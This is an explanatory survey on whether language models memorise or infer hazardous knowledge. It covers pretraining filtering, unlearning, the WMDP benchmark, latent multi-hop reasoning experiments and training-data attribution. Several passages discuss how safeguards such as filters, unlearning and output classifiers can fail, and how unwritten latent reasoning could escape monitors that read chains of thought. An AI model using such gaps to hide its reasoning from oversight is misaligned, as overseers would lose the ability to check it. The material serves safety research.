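# Whether a Language Model's Hazardous Knowledge Is Memorised from Sources or Inferred from Benign Facts

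## Why does it matter whether dangerous knowledge is memorised or inferred?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of documents to predict the next piece of a text. It may then be able to state hazardous knowledge, which is information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as with a biological or chemical weapon. This knowledge is memorised if the model gives it because documents in the collection stated it, whether or not the model repeats their wording. A model may also reach a hazardous answer that no document states through recombination, which means joining facts that it learned separately and that may each be harmless.

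Developers can remove dangerous documents from the training data, or alter the trained model so that it no longer shows what it learned from them. Both approaches have a clear target when the model has memorised the knowledge from particular documents. If the model instead inferred it by combining benign facts from textbooks and laboratory manuals, there is no dangerous document to target, and removing the benign sources would mean removing ordinary science. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may recombine the benign knowledge it retains to rebuild a capability that developers have removed. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

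### Filtering, unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model processes a large collection of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that hold whatever it learns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 410 million web documents, some 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and then on 50 billion more tokens with a larger share of science. Nobody can read that much text, so software has to do pretraining data filtering, the removal of documents or words on a topic before training. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms, and their stronger filter removed every document that contained two or more of them. A weaker version sent some of those documents to a small classifier, a second model that judged whether the text really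 concerned the topic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing single tokens rather than whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, as saying that the company filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data.

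Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, ideally without harming its other abilities. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains the texts or facts to be removed. Refusal training instead teaches a model to decline a request while the knowledge stays in the weights, where a cleverly worded prompt may still bring it out. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents unlearning as appealing because such a prompt would then have no knowledge to bring out.

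To know whether either method works, researchers need a test that is safe to publish. Li and colleagues built one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions test proxy knowledge, which is harmless but close to a hazardous topic. Li and colleagues looked for precursors, neighbours and components of the information that worried them, and removed whatever an expert flagged as sensitive.

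Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test of the proxy. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public score tracks the more sensitive knowledge, at least for those models and this question format.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP therefore mostly measures whether a model has the individual pieces of knowledge. A low score is also inconclusive, because a model could do badly on questions close to the hazardous topic and still know more distant, ordinary facts that imply part of an answer.

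### One answer and five origins

Suppose someone asks a model what colour Tarrow cloth turns in sea water, and the model answers "green". Tarrow cloth and quennel, a dye that appears later in this example, are both made up.

The model may be repeating the sentence "Tarrow cloth left in the sea is green by morning" word for word from a pamphlet in its training data. Verbatim recall of this kind is well documented. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which researchers extracted phone numbers and usernames from language models.

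Or perhaps fifty documents, including a museum label, a sailor's letter and a thread on a weaving forum, each stated the fact in different words. The model answers in a sentence that appears in none of them. The knowledge is still memorised, but a search for copied wording would miss it.

Now take away every document that connects the cloth with the sea. What remains are some texts on weaving, which mention that Tarrow weavers dye with quennel, and some texts on dyes, which mention that salt water turns quennel green. Asked the question, the model replies "green" at once. If it did not guess, it joined the two facts inside the network. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning: drawing a conclusion from facts scattered over the training data, with none of them in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives a harmless demonstration. The researchers took GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and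 trained it further on distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". Afterwards the model could often identify the place as Paris, with no distances in the prompt and no written working. (That task pools thousands of measurements, where the cloth needs only two facts, and the ability was unreliable across the paper's tasks.)

With the same training data, the model may instead write: "Tarrow weavers use quennel. Salt water turns quennel green. So the cloth turns green." Reasoning written out before the answer is called a chain of thought. The facts and the conclusion are the same, but the model now combines the facts in text that a person or a program can read.

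Finally, the user may paste an article about Tarrow cloth into the prompt, or a search tool may fetch one. The model can then answer by reading the article, without already knowing anything about the cloth. Tests that supply a text containing the answer are called open-book tests, while closed-book tests require the model to answer from its weights alone.

Real answers often mix these origins. A model that explains how to restore an old Tarrow sail might recite a temperature from a manual, paraphrase a washing method that hundreds of pages describe, infer what the salt will do, and take the price of the dye from a search result. The question of whether knowledge is memorised or inferred therefore applies to each step of an answer, and one missing step may make the whole answer useless.

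### The counterfactual test

The word "green" looks the same wherever it came from. The most direct way to find its origin is to train one model on all the documents and a second in the same way but without the documents that state the answer, then ask both the question. If only the first model answers correctly, the answer depended on something in the removed documents. If both answer correctly, the second model had another way to reach the answer.

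Zhang and colleagues gave this idea a formal definition for a single document *x*:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A* is the training procedure, and *M* is the share of the tokens in *x* that the resulting model predicts correctly. The first term is the average of *M* over models trained on *x*, and the second is the average over models that were not. To estimate both, the team trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not.

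One news report set entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens correctly 65 percentage points more often than models that were not. An article about stock options, written to a template, scored 0.036, because leaving it out made little difference when many near-copies remained in the data. The same would happen with the fifty documents on Tarrow cloth. If the museum label were left out, forty-nine statements of the fact would remain, and a careless reader of the result would conclude that the model had not memorised the fact.

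A test for a widely known fact therefore has to remove, at once, all the documents that state it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for a whole topic by comparing models trained with and without the documents that their filters flagged. They repeated some documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens, and less training could not explain a lower score. To check whether the filtered models had merely had less practice with multiple-choice questions, they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on about 99,000 texts in that format. Both scores rose by roughly two points, and the gap between them remained.

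Even so, a fall in the score does not prove that the model had memorised the answers. A broad filter also removes harmless documents, which may have contained the facts from which a model would have inferred the answer. In O'Brien and colleagues' checks, roughly half of the documents that the term list flagged were not about the target topic, and the list includes common immunology terms such as "memory B cells". In the cloth example, a filter that removed everything on dyes would stop the model from inferring the answer as well as from reciting it.

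The test is also expensive. *Deep Ignorance* pretrained its models under a $476,000 computing contract, and they were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that cost makes such work rare in public research, and that companies able to do it disclose little about their pretraining.

Where both models exist, one number expresses how much survived. The retained share is the part of a model's above-chance score that is left when the source documents are gone:

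$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{filtered score} - \text{chance}}{\text{full score} - \text{chance}}$$

If the full model correctly answers 65% of a set of four-choice questions about cloth and the filtered model 45%, where guessing would give 25%, then the filtered model retains (45 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 50%, of the full model's above-chance score. Dividing 45 by 65 without correcting for guessing would give 69% and understate the filter's effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering at Anthropic cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline. If that means a third of the above-chance score, the retained share was about 67%.

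### Four reasons why a score can survive

A retained share of 50% could mean that half of this knowledge is inferred, but at least three more mundane explanations have to be ruled out first.

The filter may have missed documents. A filter that searches for the word "Tarrow" will let through a letter about "the valley weavers' cloth, which came up from the wreck quite green". In O'Brien and colleagues' checks, the term list caught 98% of the documents it should have caught, but the labelled documents came almost entirely from scientific papers, some of which the team had a model rewrite as lectures, exams and articles. They point out that the same knowledge could appear in real lecture transcripts, news stories or exam questions, where the catch rate is unknown. Even a low miss rate can leave many documents behind in a collection of 410 million.

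Harmless-looking documents may have stated parts of the answer. For example, a question might offer four options, "green within a night", "red within a night", "black within a week" and "no change", and a travel memoir might mention in passing a crew in sea-stained green Tarrow shirts. No filter for textile chemistry would flag the memoir. It doesn't give the timing, but only one option is green, so the model can pick it without combining facts. Roughly, a case counts as recombination only if no single document would have been enough to settle the question.

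Models may be able to guess the answers to a test, which is a serious problem with WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. They then showed three language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the team dropped those and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together. It assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the most likely one counts as its choice.

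Guessing can badly distort the retained share. In the earlier example with scores of 65% and 45%, suppose that a model with no knowledge of cloth could reach 40% from patterns in the options. The true floor would then be 40%, and the retained share would fall from 50% to (45 − 40) / (65 − 40), or 20%, even though neither model had changed.

The remaining possibility, and the only one that counts as recombination, is that the model inferred the answer. The texts on weaving and the texts on dyes both passed the filter, as they should have, and the model combined them. To show this, researchers would have to search the filtered data for any statement of the answer, discard the guessable questions, and confirm that the model knows both parts. They would have stronger evidence if they also removed the texts on quennel and the model could no longer answer. *Connecting the Dots* avoids much of this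 work by using a random number, 50337, as the label for a city, so no document could have stated which city it stood for.

The retained share is therefore an upper limit on how much of the filtered model's score comes from recombination, but only under the conditions of the test. For example, a model may fail when it must answer immediately but succeed when it can write a chain of thought.

### What each safeguard leaves open

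Removing the sources from the training data works against recitation and widely stated facts, to the extent that the filter finds the relevant documents. It doesn't stop a model from using text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on open-book questions about the topic that the filters had targeted. Removing the sources works against recombination only if the developer also removes some of the harmless facts that the model would combine. Much of that material is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

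A developer can suppress knowledge in the weights without finding every document that contains it. Li and colleagues designed their unlearning method to generalise from a limited sample to a whole field of hazardous knowledge. But if unlearning removes the fact that Tarrow cloth turns green and leaves the facts about the weavers and the dye, the model may still infer the answer, silently or in writing. Some suppression methods also limit the model's use of information in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, made O'Brien and colleagues' models worse at answering even when the prompt included the relevant passage.

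A classifier that checks requests and outputs can catch a dangerous answer whether the model recited it, inferred it or copied it from a web page. A written chain of thought gives the classifier more to check. The classifier will make mistakes, and it only works where the developer runs the model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the checks. Dangerous knowledge that an open-weight model infers by combining benign facts is therefore harder to control, because the developer has no dangerous document to remove beforehand and can't inspect the outputs afterwards.

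## Can models work out facts that no training document states?

*Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 paper in which a model identified "City 50337" as Paris, appears to report the first direct test of whether a model can piece together censored knowledge. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could combine the indirect evidence that remains after filtering, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, without writing out its reasoning.

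They tested this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each experiment they chose a hidden value *z*, such as the identity of a city, and fine-tuned the model on documents they had written, each of which depended on *z* without stating it. Then they asked questions of a different kind, which the model could answer reliably only if it had inferred *z*.

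### The unknown city

The researchers picked Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos and gave each a random five-digit code. For each coded city they chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no close neighbour would reveal the answer. They calculated each distance, added a random error of up to 200 kilometres either way and rounded to the nearest hundred. One training example gave the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. Other examples gave the compass direction from one place to another. With several phrasings of each question, there were 5,045 examples per coded city, and the researchers trained the model on each example once.

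Knowing that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago narrows its location only to a circle. Adding its distance from Sydney leaves the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance is usually enough to choose between them. A person could do this with a globe and string, but GPT-3.5 had to do something equivalent through changes to its weights, using what it had learned in pretraining about where the known cities are.

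The researchers then asked which city each code stood for. Averaged over ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and all five cities, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that always answered "Paris" would have scored 20%. The researchers also asked which food people commonly eat in the coded city, with five options, four of them from nearby countries. For Paris, the options included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington. The model put 57% of its probability on the right dish, compared with 20% for random guessing. This question takes an extra step because the model has to connect the code to France and then France to the dish.

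Two features made the experiment easier than the problem that worries developers. Every prompt, in training and in testing, described the model as an assistant at a GPS company that encodes cities as numbers, so the model never had to work out that the numbers stood for cities. The five cities were also famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The researchers attributed these errors to a strong bias towards well-known cities from pretraining, and chose famous cities for that reason. If a hazardous detail appears in few documents, a model may similarly give a more familiar wrong answer.

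### Four other tasks

The remaining experiments used the same method on coins, arithmetic and logic.

| Task | What one training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction between a coded city and another place | Which city the code stands for | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between similar coins |
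| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The rule, such as *x* + 14 | Correct definitions for most simple rules, trouble with more complex ones |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two of five possible functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several unknown 0-or-1 values is odd or even | Each separate value | 80% probability on the right value |

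The coin task gives an idea of how much evidence a model can pool. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The fine-tuned models were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin put more probability on the answer "0.8" than those trained on the 70% coin. The researchers could use that difference alone to identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on.

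The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning and asked it the same questions. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden value during training, rather than recalling the examples and reasoning over them when questioned. If so, a developer who read everything the model wrote would see only the conclusion, not the inference that produced it. The comparison is rough because the prompt held far fewer examples than the fine-tuning set and the researchers did not try to improve the prompted model's performance.

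GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were given. The researchers left out the Functions task because of the cost. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so its advantage on those three came from drawing the inference. This might mean that the ability grows with scale, but OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models differ, and the researchers called for more careful comparisons.

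They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with hazardous material, which would demand much more complex inferences. They had also built each training set around one kind of hidden structure, whereas the evidence in pretraining data is scattered among unrelated documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups their paper with work that found a related ability. Models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked.

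### Two facts learned separately

In all five tasks, the model saw many observations of the same hidden thing. The Tarrow cloth example needs only two facts, linked by the dye. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the linking item the bridge.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 such pairs of facts about characters in a made-up saga. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city named Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Because the facts are fictional, no pretraining document could have supplied the answer.

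The team fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on every fact, phrased 30 ways, and kept the two facts in each pair in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without a chain of thought, to give the models practice at combining facts. The team then asked the models two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

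The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They also answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but all four scored at chance when they had to answer at once. On the two open-weight models, the researchers could also check for a slight preference for the right answer, but these models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other answers.

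Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so it must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. If the only problem were that models stored some facts in the wrong order, about half of the pairs should still be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The researchers forced Llama to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, but accuracy stayed near the level of random guessing. They then rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge internally, which didn't help either.

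Llama did combine facts in easier conditions. It scored above chance when the two facts in each pair appeared in the same training document, although distracting text between them could lower the score. This is a weak case of recombination, because a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. Llama also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs.

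The most informative success came when only one of the facts was invented. For instance, the team trained Llama on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the questions that required both. No document could have linked an invented person to Odersky, so these answers are solid evidence that a model can combine separately learned facts without writing out its reasoning. The model still missed most of the questions for which it could recall both facts.

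Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model can fail to combine two facts it has learned because the entity linking them has to serve as both an output and an input. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it needs Hay as an input. An internal state that works well for producing the name may be useless for looking up the birthplace.

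### What newer measurements add

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) repeated the half-invented test and got a similar result. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the joined questions, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. Shi then altered the fine-tuning so that the invented fact produced the same internal state as reading the bridge's name, and the score rose to 49%. This supports the idea that the bridge was stored in an unusable form. It also means that some of the failure in these experiments comes from fine-tuning rather than from a general limit on models.

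Models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning when the facts come from pretraining, as most of the facts needed to infer hazardous knowledge would. Shi found that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters combined pairs of facts from their pretraining about half the time, and a model with 14 billion parameters did so 61% of the time.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with their written reasoning switched off. The questions linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and each model was scored only on questions for which it knew every fact separately. A two-fact question might ask for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The paper reports Wikidata results for three models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, which answered between 37% and 64% of the two-fact questions correctly. None of the three answered more than 12% of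 the four-fact questions correctly.

The same models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models then correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of the three-fact ones. Accuracy also fell here as questions needed more facts, and the best model correctly answered 29% of the six-fact questions.

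Even the 37% to 64% may overstate how often models join facts silently. A biography of Steven Spielberg will probably mention both *Jaws* and the year of his birth, and a model that learned the two together doesn't need to join separate facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains with a direct Wikidata link between items that were not neighbours in the chain, but web pages can connect items that Wikidata does not. Yang, Kassner and colleagues went further in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* and excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues read that work as showing that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' apparent success on real-world two-hop questions.

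Experiments that control all of a model's training help explain the uneven results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on symbolic facts and a sample of two-hop questions. The models eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in two-hop training questions, and improved partially if only the second fact had. If a model had seen the second fact only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, report much the same for a standard transformer when the bridge, the entity linking the two facts, appears in no two-hop training example. By analogy, models should be more likely to combine facts silently on widely discussed subjects, where the second fact already appears as a step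 in an inference in many documents, than on obscure ones. Nobody has shown this for hazardous topics.

Scale also matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens, that had to answer a two-hop question using seven short sentences in the prompt about who was born in which year. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also held 500 tokens of unrelated text. Detkov and colleagues set a different task for the three released models that had joined two Wikidata facts from the prompt without error. Given a list of the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, these models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they named a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Having the facts in the prompt therefore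 helps much more with some tasks than with others.

Developers may find a way round this weakness, which seems to lie in how current transformers process facts. Both studies that trained models from scratch found that looped designs, which pass information through the same layers more than once, could overcome it. However, Zhang and Chen's looped models lost much of their accuracy again when trained on every token, as language models normally are.

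### What a written chain of thought changes

When a model writes out its reasoning, it no longer has to handle the bridge internally. If it is asked where Russ's spouse was born, it first writes that Russ is married to Hay. It can then read "Hay" as it would any word in the question, and it only has to recall where Hay was born, which it can do. Writing moves facts from memory into the context, and the three models in Detkov and colleagues' Wikidata test joined two facts every time when both were in the context.

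The gain grows with the number of facts. Suppose a model recalls each fact in a chain correctly with probability *p*, and that errors at different steps are independent. If it writes out every step, it completes a chain of *n* facts with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = p^{\,n}$$

With *p* = 0.95 and four facts, that comes to about 81%. Detkov and colleagues' models, which had learned every fact, got at most 12% of four-fact questions right when they had to answer immediately from memory. The 81% figure ignores mistakes in combining the facts, but the difference is too large for such mistakes to explain.

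A filtered model that scores low when it must answer at once may therefore lack the underlying facts, or it may have them but be unable to combine them without writing out its reasoning. The retained share needs measuring with and without written reasoning. A gap between the two results would be a sign of recombination, provided that the test with written reasoning also rules out guessing. The same precaution applies to tests of unlearning.

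Balesni and colleagues ran their experiments with oversight in mind. If a model can do complicated reasoning only in writing, a monitor that reads the writing has a good chance of catching it. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions from two-hop questions, because small changes in the set-up shift performance from chance level to success. They recommend testing directly whether models can complete harmful tasks without revealing their intentions in the text.

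Success on two-hop questions shows that a model can follow a chain of facts, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can find the chain itself. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" includes both steps, finding the spouse and then the birthplace. "What colour does Tarrow cloth turn in sea water?" doesn't mention a dye, so the model has to realise that the dye matters before it can recall the two facts. A real technical question may have dozens of possible chains to try, most of which don't lead to the answer.

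### New results in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics test whether a model can find the reasoning that leads to an answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected them from 652 open ones for their mathematical interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

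A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It disproved one statement with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which raised the total to 5 problems at a cost of more than $220,000. Some successes were repeatable, such as the counterexample to the first statement, which Astra found in all six attempts.

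Others have since solved more of the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtain their most impressive mathematical results, so its own runs are easier to interpret.

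These runs are especially useful for distinguishing inferred knowledge from memorised knowledge because the models could not have memorised a solution. Nobody had published one, and no model that Epoch AI tested had training data from after June 2026. Astra reached conclusions that no training document stated.

However, the model could write as much as it liked, run code, use a computer algebra system and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The results therefore show what a strong model can do with known material, tools and days of work, but not how much of that material it had stored in its weights.

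The score of 3% is also a low estimate of how often the model finds a solution, because the benchmark requires a formal proof. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the ordinary proof ran to 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because a result that the paper could cite had not yet been formalised in Lean. A model might have the right idea but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalising it.

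### From proofs to laboratory work

Results on Erdős problems are weak evidence about biology, where many of the worries about hazardous knowledge lie, mainly because the two fields check their results differently. Astra could write a piece of a proof, run Lean, read the error and try again, hundreds of times if the budget allowed. A wrong idea used only a little computing. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on other proofs by Astra, notes that the check removes any need to trust the model, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. In biology, the corresponding check is a laboratory experiment, which takes materials, equipment, skilled staff and often weeks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, and that checking is more complex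 and expensive in the life sciences.

Mathematics is also unusual because a valid proof from true premises guarantees its conclusion. Inferences about physical things carry no such guarantee. Tarrow cloth might stay blue in the sea after all, because the weavers fix the dye with a mineral that no text mentions. Reasoning over the texts would not reveal this, but soaking the cloth in sea water overnight would. Similarly, a model that recombines facts about laboratory work may produce a plausible procedure that fails for a reason nobody wrote down.

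A low score in mathematics is still not reassuring, because Bloom chose problems that had defeated mathematicians. A dangerous inference could be far easier, perhaps combining two textbook facts that nobody had put side by side in print. The Erdős results are evidence that models can reach new conclusions when they can easily check their work, but don't show how well models do when checking is difficult.

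On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company set 950 AI agents to search a huge database of genetic sequences for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours they narrowed the search to 20 candidates. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. Anthropic named the system ART and suggested that it might lead to a new gene-editing tool.

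Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he told reporters that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had identified its main features more than a year earlier. The group had not published, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre said it had shared its key findings in doing so. He feared that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the Copenhagen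 work. It adds that Anthropic credits earlier research with identifying the enzyme; the claimed novelty is the pattern next to it.

This case is much weaker evidence of inference than the Erdős results. Epoch AI could point to problems with no known solution. In this case, somebody already knew the answer and had typed it into the model's chat window, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word about what happened to that text. Even by Anthropic's account, the agents were reading the sequences as they worked, so the discovery would be a search through supplied data, followed by an interpretation that drew on known biology. It wouldn't show whether Claude could have reached the idea from its weights alone.

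Checking has been slow. Anthropic's researchers haven't established what the viral sequences do, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said that they don't demonstrate gene editing. It is just as hard for outsiders to determine where the discovery came from. The direct test would be to repeat the search with a Claude trained without the Copenhagen conversations, but if Anthropic's statement is accurate, the Claude that made the discovery was already trained without them.

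## Can a dangerous answer be traced to its training documents?

The dispute over Anthropic's viral system shows how hard it is to establish where a model's answer came from. The strongest test is to train a second model without the suspected sources, but that costs far too much to repeat for every worrying answer. Three cheaper options are to search the training data for text that matches the answer, to estimate how much each document affected it, and to follow the computation inside the model. The first two are forms of training data attribution, the attempt to identify which training documents contributed to an output.

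### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the full training data of the institute's open OLMo models, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. To avoid scanning all of it, the tool uses an index, described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so that any phrase from an answer falls next to its closest match. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the ones made of the rarest words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 460 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

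OLMoTrace would find the pamphlet on Tarrow cloth if a model recited it, but would do much worse with the fifty documents that state the same fact in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows a similar weakness with code whose variables and functions have been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than another method on pieces of 7 tokens, but much worse on pieces longer than 15. Each new name breaks the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

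A match can also mislead. Liu and colleagues describe an exam problem for which OLMo wrote out a calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same calculation appears word for word in the model's post-training data, which developers use after pretraining to teach a model how to respond. The model may have recalled the line, or it may have done the calculation and written it in the usual notation. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents the tool retrieves as causes of the output.

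Short answers are another problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. A decision takes few words, so it could hold only a small share of the matches whether the model copied its judgment or worked it out. A short answer such as "green" would also match millions of documents, nearly all of them irrelevant.

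### Estimating a document's effect

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more or less, without training the model again. The formula is

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for the document and *f* for the log-probability that the model gives to the answer. The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts the document.

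The last term in the formula, the gradient of the loss, gives the direction in which changing the weights would make the model worse at predicting the document. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The middle term is the inverse of the Hessian *H*, a table of how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. The inverse shrinks changes that would worsen the model's predictions of other documents and allows larger ones where those predictions would barely be affected. The first term measures how much the answer's log-probability responds to each change in the weights. A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

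Suppose a toy model has two weights, the gradient of the loss on the Tarrow pamphlet is (−2, −1), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Counting the pamphlet more heavily in training would then shift the weights in the direction (2/4, 1/1), or (0.5, 1). If the log-probability of "green" responds to the two weights at rates of 1 and 0.2, the pamphlet's influence is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.7. Leaving out the curvature, as some methods do to save computation, would give 2.2. In a collection of *N* documents, each document contributes 1/*N* of the training loss, so removing the pamphlet should lower the log-probability by about 0.7/*N*.

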